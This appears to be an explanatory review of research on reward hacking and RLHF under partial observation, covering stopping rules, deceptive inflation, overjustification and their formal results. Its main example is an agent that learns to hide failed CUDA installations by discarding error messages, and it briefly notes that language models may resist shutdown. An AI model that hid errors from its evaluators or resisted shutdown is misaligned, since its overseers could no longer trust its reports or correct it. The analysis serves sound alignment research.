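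Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids and random decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments without the rule and in none with it, but agents using the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. These losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle might fall, even if most would still rise. The researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

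### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes that the evaluator build the best proxy she can and let the agent optimise it until true utility starts to fall. She then stops the agent, looks for a better proxy and starts again. This rule doesn't require her to know an angle or measure true utility or any sensitivities. She only needs to notice whether things are getting better or worse.

This rule guarantees less than Proposition 5. It may never reach the best state or produce any gain, since true utility can fall from the start. It can also stop too soon if a temporary decline would have led to something better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under general conditions, when a language model optimises a proxy while answering, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. If true reward has risen and then begun to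 fall, it will not recover, so stopping loses nothing. The attribute model has no such guarantee, because the agent can take any route.

The evaluator cannot rely on the proxy to decide when to stop, because it can keep rising after true utility has peaked, as it does in the happiness example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about AI training and concludes that a stopping rule needs a protected, independent source of evidence about quality. *EvalStop* (2026) applies this idea to RLHF by stopping a training run after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeping the best version so far. In simulations with artificial training curves, it wrongly stopped only 1.5 per cent of healthy runs.

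Delays are a more serious problem. Suppose the agent in the exponential example starts at (−1, 1) and raises s1 by 0.1 a day. True utility peaks at −0.74 on day 20. If news of its effects takes 10 days to arrive, the evaluator stops the agent at about (2, 0), where true utility is −1.14, still much better than the initial −3.09. If the news takes 60 days, she stops it at about (7, −5), where true utility is −148.41.

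Even if she learns of the decline promptly, she has to work out whether the agent caused it, and the agent has to let her switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers this problem more tractable than finding an optimal proxy for every state.

The rule depends most on the evaluator's impression of whether things are getting better. In the attribute model, the agent can change the world but not what she sees of it. An agent that could also influence what she sees might keep her from noticing the decline that should make her stop.

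## An agent that hides an installation error

Lang and colleagues illustrate their model of feedback under partial observation with Example A, in which an AI assistant sets up a user's computer. The assistant has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, and it may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log of the messages that the assistant's commands produce. By adding `2> /dev/null` to a command, the assistant can discard error messages before they reach the log.

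The example is deliberately small, but Lang and colleagues expect the same effect to occur in practice in larger systems with logs thousands of lines long.

### Three ways to finish the job

Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. Either attempt succeeds with probability p. The evaluator's true rewards are:

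- 1 for installing the drivers
- 10 for installing CUDA
- −5 for a failed CUDA installation that appears in the log
- −5 − r for a failed CUDA installation that the agent hides

Stopping adds nothing. The number r, which is zero or more, measures how much worse the evaluator finds a failure when the agent has hidden it. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, says in an interview that failing is worse than not trying because a failed installation might break something else on the computer (*33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan, 2024).

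Suppose that p is 0.5 and r is 1. An agent that stops after installing the drivers has a return of 1. If it also tries to install CUDA with normal logging, its return is 11 if the installation succeeds and −4 if it fails, for an average of 3.5. If it suppresses errors, its return is 11 or −5, for an average of 3. The best policy is therefore to try to install CUDA with normal logging.

### From the log to a belief

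The model represents what the evaluator sees with an observation function, which assigns to each state the message, if any, that it leaves in the log. Installing the drivers leaves a success message, and so does installing CUDA, whether or not the agent suppressed errors. A failed installation leaves an error message unless the agent suppressed errors, in which case it leaves no message. Stopping also leaves no message.

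A log that mentions only the drivers therefore fits two trajectories. Either the agent stopped, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The evaluator's belief, written B(trajectory | log), is the probability she assigns to each trajectory after seeing the log. Lang and colleagues write p_hide for the probability of the hidden failure. In this example she considers only trajectories that could have produced the log, so the probability she assigns to stopping is 1 − p_hide. Her belief can otherwise be any set of probabilities that add up to 1, even an unreasonable one.

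She then judges a run by its apparent return, which is the return she expects given her belief:

G_obs(run) = the sum, over all trajectories, of B(trajectory | log of the run) × G(trajectory).

If p_hide is 0.5, a log that mentions only the drivers has an apparent return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The possible runs that begin with the drivers then look like this:

| What happened after the drivers | CUDA message in the log | True return | Apparent return |
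|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | none | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid it | none | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed with normal logging | error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | success | 11 | 11 |

She compares two runs using the Boltzmann rule, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. Suppose β = 1. A hidden failure has an apparent return of −2 and a logged failure has one of −4, so she prefers the hidden failure about 88% of the time. If she could see both runs in full, she would prefer the logged failure about 73% of the time.

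### What the reward model learns

Standard RLHF inverts the Boltzmann rule as if the evaluator saw everything, so it recovers G_obs instead of G, up to an additive constant. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average apparent return, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs, rather than the highest average true return, J.

This is their Proposition 4.1: *if observations are deterministic, a policy is optimal according to RLHF with unlimited comparisons if it maximises J_obs.*

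In Example A, we can work out exactly which rewards fit the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues assume that she is equally suspicious of a log with no messages at all, which could mean that the agent did nothing or that it tried CUDA without the drivers and hid the failure. If stopping has a reward of 0, the reward model then learns the following:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
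| Drivers installed | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA installed | 10 | 13 |
| Logged failure | −5 | −2 |
| Hidden failure | −6 | 0 |

The worst state in the example gets the same reward as stopping, because the evaluator cannot tell the two apart. The reward model receives the whole trajectory, including the suppressed error, but the evaluator's view is obstructed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces the failure to this mismatch. The extra information doesn't help here, because the reward model's training signal comes entirely from the evaluator, who lacks that information.

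The proposition needs deterministic observations because the learner inverts one probability for each pair of runs. Suppose one run's log has an apparent return of 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another run's log always has an apparent return of 0. If β = 1, the evaluator prefers the first run 98 per cent of the time when its apparent return is 4 and 50 per cent of the time when it is 0, or about 74 per cent overall. The learner inverts 74 per cent to get a difference of about 1.05, but the average apparent returns differ by 2.

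The proposition also assumes that the reward model can represent any return function. In Example A, apparent returns break down into rewards for individual states. When they don't, a reward model that scores states one at a time might learn something else. Lang and colleagues leave this complication aside. They do argue that the problem extends to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, because the preferences still come from the same partial view.

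### How much suspicion stops the hiding

With p_hide at 0.5, the three policies compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers | True average (J) | Apparent average (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors, even though the evaluator thinks a log with no errors is as likely as not to hide a failure. This happens because she still sees a 50% chance that nothing failed, and she rates that outcome much higher than a visible failure.

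To find out how suspicious she would have to be, we only need to compare failed installations, since successful ones look the same with or without suppression. A logged failure has an apparent return of −4. A hidden failure has an apparent return of

(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide × (5 + r).

This is higher than −4 if p_hide is below 5/(5 + r), so suppressing errors looks better than normal logging below this threshold and worse above it. The chance of success, p, doesn't affect the threshold, because it is the same for both policies.

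If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Few evaluators would be that suspicious without a specific reason. Suppose the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule, knows that half of all installations fail, and has prior estimates of how often agents stop and how often they suppress errors. For p_hide to exceed 5/6, she would have to believe beforehand that the agent was more than ten times as likely to suppress errors as to stop.

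The threshold falls as hidden failures become more serious, because even a small suspicion then makes a silent log look bad:

| Extra penalty for hiding (r) | Suspicion needed to stop it | True loss if the agent hides (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never enough | 0 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 45 | 10% | 22.5 |

So a strong dislike of hidden failures gives an evaluator some protection, but only if she suspects that they happen. If she gives them a probability of 1 per cent, the agent will still suppress errors when r is 400, and she loses 200 on average. A trusting evaluator can therefore lose much more than a suspicious one before the feedback starts to discourage hiding.

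Lang and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation. They calculated the probability that a synthetic evaluator would prefer one trajectory to the other in each of the 28 pairs of distinct trajectories, trained a reward model on these probabilities and computed the best policy for the learned rewards. They kept p at 0.5 and varied r and p_hide. In every case, the agent switched from suppressing errors to normal logging where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra and shows that ordinary reward learning finds the predicted solution. It provides little evidence about how suspicious real evaluators are, since the simulation contained no people and the agent had only a handful of possible policies.

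RLHF does worse when CUDA is unlikely to install. If p is below 1/3, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, but RLHF never selects it, however suspicious the evaluator is, unless success is impossible. An agent that suppresses errors produces the same log as one that stopped if the installation fails, and a much better-looking log if it succeeds. For example, if p is 0.1 and p_hide is 0.2, the apparent average is −0.2 for stopping and 0.92 for suppressing errors, while the true averages are 1 and −3.4. Above the threshold, the agent tries to install CUDA with normal logging, which is also worse than stopping.

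### Overestimation and deceptive inflation

To describe what has gone wrong, Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes in each direction separately. The overestimation error of a run is how far its apparent return lies above its true return, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error is how far the apparent return lies below the true one, or again 0:

- E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

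In the first case, with p and p_hide at 0.5 and r at 1, the evaluator overestimates the value of a hidden failure by 3, because she thinks it is worth −2 when it is worth −5. She underestimates the value of a run that stops after the drivers by 3. A policy's errors are averages over its runs. Suppressing errors leads to a hidden failure half the time, so its average overestimation error is 1.5. With normal logging, the overestimation and underestimation errors are both 0.

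A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if two conditions hold:

1. Its average overestimation error is higher than that of the reference policy.
2. Its average apparent return, J_obs, is also higher.

Lang and colleagues use a truly optimal policy as the reference, which here tries CUDA with normal logging. Suppressing errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the average apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5, so it meets both conditions. The second condition excludes an agent that misleads the evaluator in some respect but gains nothing because it looks worse overall.

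Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J and restate the result of Lang and colleagues as a bound. If RLHF prefers a policy with a lower true return than the best policy, that policy's evaluation error must exceed the best policy's by at least the difference in true return. In Example A, the evaluation error rises by 1.5 and the true return falls by 0.5.

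### Why the definition needs a reference policy

An evaluator with a partial view can overestimate even the best possible behaviour. In one of the paper's small examples, the best action leads to the same observation as a better outcome that the agent cannot reach reliably, so the evaluator overrates the action. It would be odd to call the agent deceptive for choosing it. Comparing policies separates the mistakes that come from the evaluator's limited view from those that the agent's behaviour adds.

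The choice of reference is not obvious, though. Emmons illustrated this to Filan with a thought experiment about a phone book. An idle agent leaves you ignorant of the names on page 79, which another agent could have read to you. If the second agent were the reference, the idle one would seem to be misleading you. The definition avoids this by counting only mistakes about the return, so names you don't care about are irrelevant. It also compares the agent with one that does the job well rather than with the best conceivable teacher.

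Filan objected that the optimal policy might give the evaluator information that is hard to provide, as a by-product of doing the task well. An ordinary agent that informed her less could then count as deceptive. Emmons replied that one could use a more modest reference policy, and that the researchers had considered letting readers choose any reference but decided against it because the choice can change the definition's meaning so much. Relying on the optimal policy is a weakness if one wants to call a particular agent deceptive, because nobody may know how to produce that policy. It matters less for predicting what RLHF will reward, which depends only on apparent returns.

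### Deception without intention

Lang and colleagues call the agent's behaviour deception, although the model doesn't represent what the agent wants or what it thinks the evaluator believes. They use a definition by Peter Park and colleagues, who define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. In the model, the rise in overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the rise in apparent return represents the outcome pursued.

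Emmons describes the result as deception by trial and error. While exploring at random, the agent sometimes adds the option that discards error messages. Runs with this option get better feedback, so training makes the option more common without the agent having to work out why it helps.

The definition fits ordinary usage best when this kind of training produced the policy. Suppose a robot opens a refrigerator door and its owner mistakenly concludes that the robot has cleaned the whole house. If this happened once by accident, few people would blame the robot. If the owner gave it a thumbs up every time, training would produce a robot that opens refrigerator doors instead of cleaning, and the word would seem more apt.

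Training can even reward an agent for hiding problems it didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, some runs start in a bad state and others in a good one, and the evaluator cannot at first tell which. After a bad start, the agent could take an extra step that is useful but would reveal how the run began. If the bad state is bad enough, RLHF selects a policy that skips this step, so the evaluator remains unsure how the run started.

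Other researchers reserve the word "deception" for intentional behaviour, and Lang and colleagues cite work that builds intention into a formal definition. The dispute is partly about words, because the evaluator ends up with the same mistaken belief either way, but it also affects how we should expect the agent to behave elsewhere. An agent that has merely learned to add an option to installation commands might behave well in a setting where that option does nothing, while an agent that aimed to mislead the evaluator would look for another method.

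### How much the assumptions matter

The model assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world. Example A hardly uses this assumption, because the agent decides whether to suppress errors before it knows whether the installation will fail, and so needs no information that the evaluator lacks at that point. Emmons thought the results would probably extend to an agent that also has a partial view, as long as it sees more than the evaluator does. He also had in mind evaluators who can see everything but cannot work out what it means, such as a chess player who examines far fewer moves than a computer. The paper doesn't model that case precisely.

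In the model, what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, not directly on the agent's actions. Example A satisfies this condition because a hidden failure and a logged failure are different states. The condition excludes an agent that describes its own work, such as one that manages a person's savings and tells her they are growing when they are not. Lang and colleagues expect such cases to arise but leave them out of the analysis.

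The evaluator also has to weigh every trajectory that fits the log and average their returns correctly. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not do this, and that in a complex environment people form beliefs about a few features of what happened instead of whole trajectories. Li and colleagues object that methods based on a belief specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks, in which an agent produces free-form text. This is a serious problem for calculating a threshold or correcting the feedback. It is less of a problem for the basic mechanism, which works whenever a person rates a silent failure above a visible one, even if nobody can write down her belief. An evaluator who never considers that an error might be hidden behaves as if p_hide were 0, which makes hiding more attractive.

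The paper shows that in some environments, no rule she could use to choose between runs would avoid the problem. Its example is abstract, but a concrete version might be an agent that is supposed to back up some files. A real backup and an empty file both produce the message "done". A real backup occasionally fails, and then she can see that there is no backup. The agent can also choose not to make one.

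Since the real backup and the empty file look identical, the learner has to give them the same value. If this value is higher than the value of no backup, the agent creates the empty file, which always produces the message. If it is lower, the agent doesn't attempt a backup. Making a real backup is never the better choice, however she compares the logs. If "done" and no backup have the same value, the agent is indifferent among all three options.

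### An evaluator who knows the policy

In the model, the evaluator's belief depends on the log and not on the policy that produced it. Lang and colleagues briefly consider an evaluator who knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. J_obs would then equal J, because her mistakes about individual runs would cancel out on average.

Suppose that an agent attempts the next installation with errors suppressed in two thirds of its runs and stops after installing the drivers in the other third. With p still at 0.5, half of the attempts fail, so hidden failures and stops each make up a third of all runs. An evaluator who knows this sets p_hide to 0.5 when the log is silent. She overestimates the return of each hidden failure by 3 and underestimates the return of each stop by 3. These errors cancel because the two outcomes are equally common, so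 the apparent and true average returns are both about 2.33.

The general proof uses the same idea. If her probabilities are correct, averaging her belief over all the logs that a policy produces gives the actual probabilities of its trajectories. She could then judge policies correctly without observing anything, by calculating each one's average return.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) relies on a similar result in a setting where a human and an AI assistant share the same goal. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world even if the assistant blocks some of what she could have seen. Blocking makes her less certain but not systematically wrong, so they call it "interference" rather than "deception".

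Lang and colleagues call the assumption that the evaluator knows the policy unrealistic. The case also doesn't describe standard RLHF, because a reward model gives each trajectory one score, whereas here the apparent return of a silent log would depend on the policy. It would be 1 if the agent always stops and −5 if it always suppresses errors.

Training also keeps changing the policy that the evaluator needs to know. If the evaluator in the last example keeps p_hide at 0.5, which was right for the old agent, RLHF produces an agent that always suppresses errors. Its apparent average is 4.5 and its true average is 3. If she discovers this and raises p_hide to 1, a hidden failure looks worse than a logged one, so further training leads the agent back to normal logging. Silent logs then disappear, and she no longer has any evidence about what they would mean. If her suspicion gradually falls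 below 83 per cent, training will favour hiding errors again.

Filan described this as the problem of finding an equilibrium, in which the evaluator's beliefs produce an agent that matches them. In theory, it would be enough for her to know the initial policy and the exact rule by which training changes it, as Emmons and colleagues prove for their setting. No human evaluator could do this calculation for a large neural network. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered choosing the belief strategically, so that training against it leads to good behaviour, but had not analysed how a learning process would reach such an equilibrium.

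## An agent that fills its log to be believed

In the CUDA example, enough suspicion stopped the agent from hiding errors. But a suspicious evaluator also undervalues good work that doesn't appear in the log. Training on her feedback can then produce an agent that puts extra effort into making its work visible, even if she would rather it didn't. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with Example B, in which an agent has to install the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical calculations.

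By default, a failed NumPy installation leaves an error message in the log, and a successful one leaves nothing. If the agent adds the `--verbose` option, a successful installation produces a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to see.

### What silence is worth

Once Python is in place, the agent can stop, try to install NumPy with default logging, or try to install it with verbose logging. Either attempt succeeds with probability p. The reward for Python is the same in every case, so we can leave it out. The remaining true rewards are:

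- 0 for stopping
- 5 for installing NumPy with default logging
- 5 − r for installing NumPy with verbose logging, where r is a positive number that measures how much the evaluator dislikes the long log
- −1 for a failed installation, which appears in the log either way

When a log mentions only Python, the agent may have stopped or installed NumPy without logging it. Lang and colleagues write p_default for the probability that the evaluator assigns to the unlogged installation, so this log has an apparent return of 5 × p_default. The evaluator judges every other log correctly.

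If p is 0.5 and r is 1, the three policies compare as follows for a distrustful and a trusting evaluator:

| After installing Python | True average | Apparent average, p_default = 0.1 | Apparent average, p_default = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Try NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Try NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy is default logging, but neither evaluator's feedback produces it. The distrustful evaluator's feedback produces an agent that uses verbose logging, while the trusting evaluator's feedback produces one that stops after Python, because she gives it most of the credit for NumPy anyway.

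The switch between the two comes where they look equally good. Verbose logging has an apparent average of p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or p(6 − r) − 1, and stopping has one of 5 × p_default. Verbose logging therefore wins if

p_default < (p(6 − r) − 1)/5.

When p is 0.5 and r is 1, the threshold is 30 per cent. It falls to 20 per cent if r is 2, and the agent never uses verbose logging if r is 4 or more. If the installation succeeds 90 per cent of the time and r is 1, the threshold rises to 70 per cent.

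Unless success is certain, the agent never chooses default logging over stopping. A quiet success looks the same as stopping and a failure looks worse, so default logging has a lower apparent average. No level of trust leads to the best policy in Example B, whereas enough suspicion did in the CUDA example, as long as the installation was worth attempting.

Training can go wrong even if the evaluator's belief is accurate for the best policy. If the agent always used default logging, a silent log would always mean success, and the evaluator would be right to set p_default to 1. But then stopping after Python would look as good as certain success, and further training would produce an agent that never installs NumPy.

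Mistaken distrust does less harm here than mistaken trust, because verbose logging lowers the true average by 0.5, while stopping lowers it by 2. An evaluator who gave no credit for silence would judge both of these policies correctly, so she would always get the better one. She would do better still to change the default so that a successful installation prints one short line.

### Four results that did not fit

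Lang and colleagues tested the threshold with the same kind of simulation as in the CUDA example, keeping p at 0.5 and varying r and p_default. The agent's choice matched the formula in all but four settings, where it used verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would stop.

A likely cause is the form of the reward model. The formula assumes that the model can learn any apparent return, but the simulation's model gives each state a fixed reward and adds these up. The agent can also try to install NumPy before Python, which always fails and looks 1 point worse than stopping immediately. A failure after installing Python looks 1 + 5 × p_default points worse than stopping at that stage. No single reward for failure fits both differences. A model that minimised squared error, for example, would undervalue stopping after Python and overvalue failing after Python. Both errors favour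 verbose logging over stopping, as in the four settings.

### Overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the failure of the agent with the verbose log overjustification. A policy shows overjustification relative to a reference policy if two conditions hold:

1. Its average underestimation error is lower than that of the reference policy.
2. Its average true return, J, is also lower.

The reference is again a truly optimal policy, which here uses default logging. When p_default is 0.1, a quiet success is worth 5 but looks worth 0.5 to the evaluator, an underestimate of 4.5. This happens in half of the runs, so the average underestimation error is 2.25. Verbose logging reduces the error to 0 but also lowers the true average from 2 to 1.5.

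The name alludes to the overjustification effect in psychology, in which people who receive an outside reward for an activity come to depend on it to keep going. The connection is loose, since the agent in the model has no motivation of its own to lose. In the paper's own example, which is closer to the model, a doctoral student meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about what she did, but they have no time left to plan.

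In Filan's interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons gives the example of a child who has to clean the house and keeps detouring through the living room so that his parents see him carrying a broom. The detours make the cleaning take longer, and he gets in the way of the television.

Filan compared this to costly signalling in economics. In Spence's 1973 model of the job market, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, education can reveal an applicant's ability if it is so much more costly for less able applicants that they don't imitate the others. Emmons pointed out that the applicant bears the cost of the signal in such models, whereas in overjustification the human bears it and the agent benefits. Another difference is that the verbose log in Example B is convincing because a failed installation cannot produce it, not because faking it would be costly.

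Filan also wondered how much an evaluator should worry about an agent that works hard to keep her informed. Emmons saw overjustification as a trade-off between two things people want, good results and knowledge of them, rather than a new danger, and agreed that one could think of it as a tax on caution. He found it somewhat hopeful, since it means that training can reward informing the evaluator as well as deceiving her. But the agent gains only by correcting mistakes that make it look worse than it is, and would lose by correcting mistakes in its favour.

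The loss in true reward can also be large. Suppose that CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, r is 1, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 but looks to the evaluator as if it is worth −4.4. RLHF instead selects a policy that attempts the installation with normal logging, which fails nine times in ten and has a true average of −2.5. The agent makes this harmful attempt openly because the evaluator would otherwise suspect it of hiding a failed one.

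### At least one of two failures

Overjustification and deceptive inflation are the only ways for RLHF to go wrong in this model. This is the paper's Theorem 4.5:

*If observations are deterministic, a policy that is optimal according to RLHF but not truly optimal shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that is not also optimal according to RLHF.*

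The proof is short. Call the first policy the learned policy and the second the best policy.

1. For any single run, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. If the run looks better than it is, E⁺ is the difference and E⁻ is 0. If it looks worse than it is, E⁺ is 0 and E⁻ is the difference with its sign reversed. If it looks exactly as good as it is, both sides are 0.
2. Averaging over all the runs of a policy gives: average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.
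3. The learned policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy, because with deterministic observations RLHF selects policies that maximise J_obs, and the best policy is not one of them. The learned policy also has a lower J, because it is not truly optimal.
4. Subtracting the equation in step 2 for the best policy from the one for the learned policy, and rearranging, gives

(rise in average E⁺) + (fall in average E⁻) = (gain in J_obs) + (loss in J).

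5. Both terms on the right are positive, so at least one term on the left must be positive. If average E⁺ rises, the gain in J_obs makes this deceptive inflation. If average E⁻ falls, the loss in J makes it overjustification.

With the distrustful evaluator in Example B, moving from default to verbose logging leaves E⁺ at 0 and lowers E⁻ by 2.25. On the right-hand side, J_obs rises by 1.75 and J falls by 0.5, so J_obs − J rises by the same 2.25.

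The theorem has to exclude ties, although the version in the paper's appendix omits this condition. In the CUDA example with p at 0.5 and r at 1, suppressing errors and normal logging look equally good when p_hide is exactly 5/6, so RLHF could select either. Suppressing errors is actually worse, but it doesn't count as deceptive inflation, because it looks no better, or as overjustification, because E⁻ is 0 under both policies.

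The theorem also depends on comparing the learned policy with a truly optimal one. Emmons told Filan that he did not expect it to hold for an arbitrary reference policy, and Example B confirms this. With the distrustful evaluator, verbose logging looks better than stopping and is better. It reduces overestimation compared with stopping and leaves underestimation at 0, so neither label applies, even though verbose logging is not optimal.

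Much of the theorem's content is in its definitions, since the gap between appearance and truth has only two parts and Lang and colleagues named each one. The proof doesn't show how often RLHF selects a bad policy, which of the failures to expect, or how much the evaluator loses. A loss of 0.001 and a loss of 1,000 can get the same label. The equation in step 4 does limit the loss if one knows how wrong the evaluator can be. The loss in J cannot exceed the change in her errors, which is the bound Li and colleagues state. If she never misjudges a run by more than 1 point in either direction, she can lose at most 2 points on average from RLHF.

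### Both labels for an agent that does nothing

The word "overjustification" suggests an agent that spends something on informing the evaluator, but the definition doesn't require this. With the trusting evaluator in Example B, the learned policy stops after installing Python. It adds nothing to the log. Yet in the paper's table of experiments, both labels apply to it:

| | Default logging (best policy) | Stopping (learned policy) |
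|---|---|---|
| Average overestimation error | 0 | 4.5 |
| Average underestimation error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Apparent average | 1.75 | 4.5 |
| True average | 2 | 0 |

Deceptive inflation is the natural description of this policy, since the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that the agent installed a package it never touched. The policy also meets the definition of overjustification, because its underestimation error and true average are both lower. But the evaluator has learned nothing, and the error is lower only because the agent no longer does any of the good work that she used to underestimate slightly.

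A policy can therefore show overjustification without the evaluator being better informed. One also has to check that overestimation has not risen and, ideally, look at how the agent reduced the underestimation.

### Good luck, bad luck and appearances

The paper's appendix has smaller examples that distinguish these ideas further. In one, an agent hides a bad start by skipping a useful step. In the same environment with different rewards, the agent gives up some reward to reveal a good start.

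Each run in this environment begins in a good state, a bad state or the final state. The evaluator cannot tell the good and bad states apart, but she recognises the final one. From the good state, the agent can go to the final state directly or make a detour through the bad state. The agent can take this detour only if the run began in the good state, so the evaluator can tell from the extra step that it did.

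Suppose the good state is worth 10, the bad state −1 and the final state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. After a good start, the true return is 10 for the direct route and 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 for the detour. If the evaluator thinks that a direct run is equally likely to have begun in either state, the direct route's apparent return is 4.5. The detour's apparent return is 9.1, so RLHF selects it, although it lowers the true return by 0.9 only to show the evaluator a good start that the agent did not influence.

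Another example has four actions, w, x, y and z. Actions w and x normally lead to one observation, and y and z to another. After either observation, the evaluator considers the two possible outcomes equally likely. The example shows that the gap between a policy's appearance and the truth is a poor guide to whether the policy is optimal.

First, suppose the outcomes of w, x, y and z are worth 10, −100, 6 and 4, and that z occasionally goes wrong and leads to the outcome of x. The best action is w, but it looks like x, so its apparent return is −45. RLHF selects y, which looks worth 5 and is worth 6, so the evaluator gets 4 points less than she would from w. The agent meets the definition of overjustification because her underestimation falls from 55 to 1, although it only avoids an action that she might mistake for x.

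Now suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, and that w leads to z's outcome half the time. The average true return of w is then 5, so x is the best action, with a return of 8. RLHF also selects x, which looks worth 9. The evaluator overrates this agent by 1 point, but no other policy would serve her better. An auditor who discovered only this error would have no reason to retrain the agent.

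### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model and the proof concerns the return function that RLHF learns. Lang and colleagues point out that DPO is a special case of inverse preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh introduced in 2023. Hejna and Sadigh proved that their method converges to a policy that maximises an implicit reward, chosen to match the human's preferences as well as possible. If those preferences come from partial observations, the implicit return is again G_obs, and Theorem 4.5 applies.

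The argument relies on the same idealised assumptions as the original result, including deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons. In its usual form, DPO also penalises the model for moving away from its initial behaviour, so the trained model need not maximise J_obs exactly. But steps 1, 2 and 4 of the proof hold for any two policies, however they were produced. If one policy looks better than another but is actually worse, at least one of the two labels applies to it. The same would be true if a company chose between two finished AI systems by watching demonstrations.

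Learning the evaluator's preferences more accurately would not help either. In an online discussion of the paper by Lang and colleagues, Lang agreed with a reader that the problem would remain even if the return the evaluator assigns to each set of observations were already known. To get a different result, the learner would have to depart from these apparent returns in the right direction. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* notes that research on weak-to-strong generalisation attempts this. This research uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, and relies on the model's own tendencies to steer it towards the true return despite the supervisor's mistakes.

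## A learner that knows what the evaluator could not see

Standard RLHF fails under partial observation because the learner interprets the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. An obvious repair is to tell the learner what she saw and what she inferred from it. If she thinks a silent log hides a failure half the time, the learner can treat her rating of that log as a rating of an even mixture of runs with a hidden failure and runs with none. Lang and colleagues study the best case, in which the learner has unlimited comparisons and knows the evaluator's belief exactly, and work out what it can infer about the true return function G.

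### What the feedback cannot settle

Suppose an agent can produce one of three runs. Runs a and b leave the same log, and an evaluator who sees it thinks they are equally likely. Run c leaves a different log, which she reads correctly. The true returns are 4 for a, −2 for b and 2 for c. The shared log has an apparent return of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. With β = 1, she prefers run c's log to the shared log about 73 per cent of the time.

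If the returns of a and b were swapped, to −2 and 4, the shared log would still have an apparent return of 1 and she would make the same choices, but the best run would be b instead of a. A learner that settles on the wrong pair of returns trains the agent to produce a run worth −2. Returns of 1,000 and −998 would also fit her choices, so the feedback puts no limit on how much return this mistake could lose.

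Standard RLHF would assign a return of 1 to both a and b, so it would choose c and get 2. A learner that knows the evaluator's belief can therefore do worse than one that ignores the limits on what she sees. Lang and colleagues also report such a case.

Their general result uses two sets of functions. The first is the kernel of a table B that records the evaluator's belief. B has a row for each log and a column for each trajectory, and each entry is the probability she gives to that trajectory after seeing that log. The apparent return of a log is the average of the returns in G, weighted by the probabilities in its row. The kernel, written ker B, contains every function on trajectories whose weighted average is zero in every row. In the example, these functions assign some number to a, the negative of that number to b and zero to c. Adding one of them to G changes the returns but leaves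 every apparent return the same.

The second set comes from the assumption that returns are sums of rewards for states. Γ (gamma) adds up these rewards along a trajectory, and its image, im Γ, is the set of all return functions that can be produced this way. This assumption can rule out some candidates. For example, if a and b passed through the same states in a different order, and later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, their returns would have to be equal. The learner could then conclude that both are worth 1.

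Theorem 5.2 of the paper combines the two sets:

*A return function G̃ produces the same feedback as G if and only if G̃ = G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ.*

Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. If it contains only the zero function, the feedback determines all returns up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

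The proof resembles the one for an evaluator who sees everything. Inverting the Boltzmann rule gives the differences between apparent returns. If G̃ and G give the same differences, their apparent returns differ by the same constant c for every log. Each row of B sums to 1, so G̃ − G − c is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃ and G are both sums of state rewards, and giving every state the same reward produces the constant.

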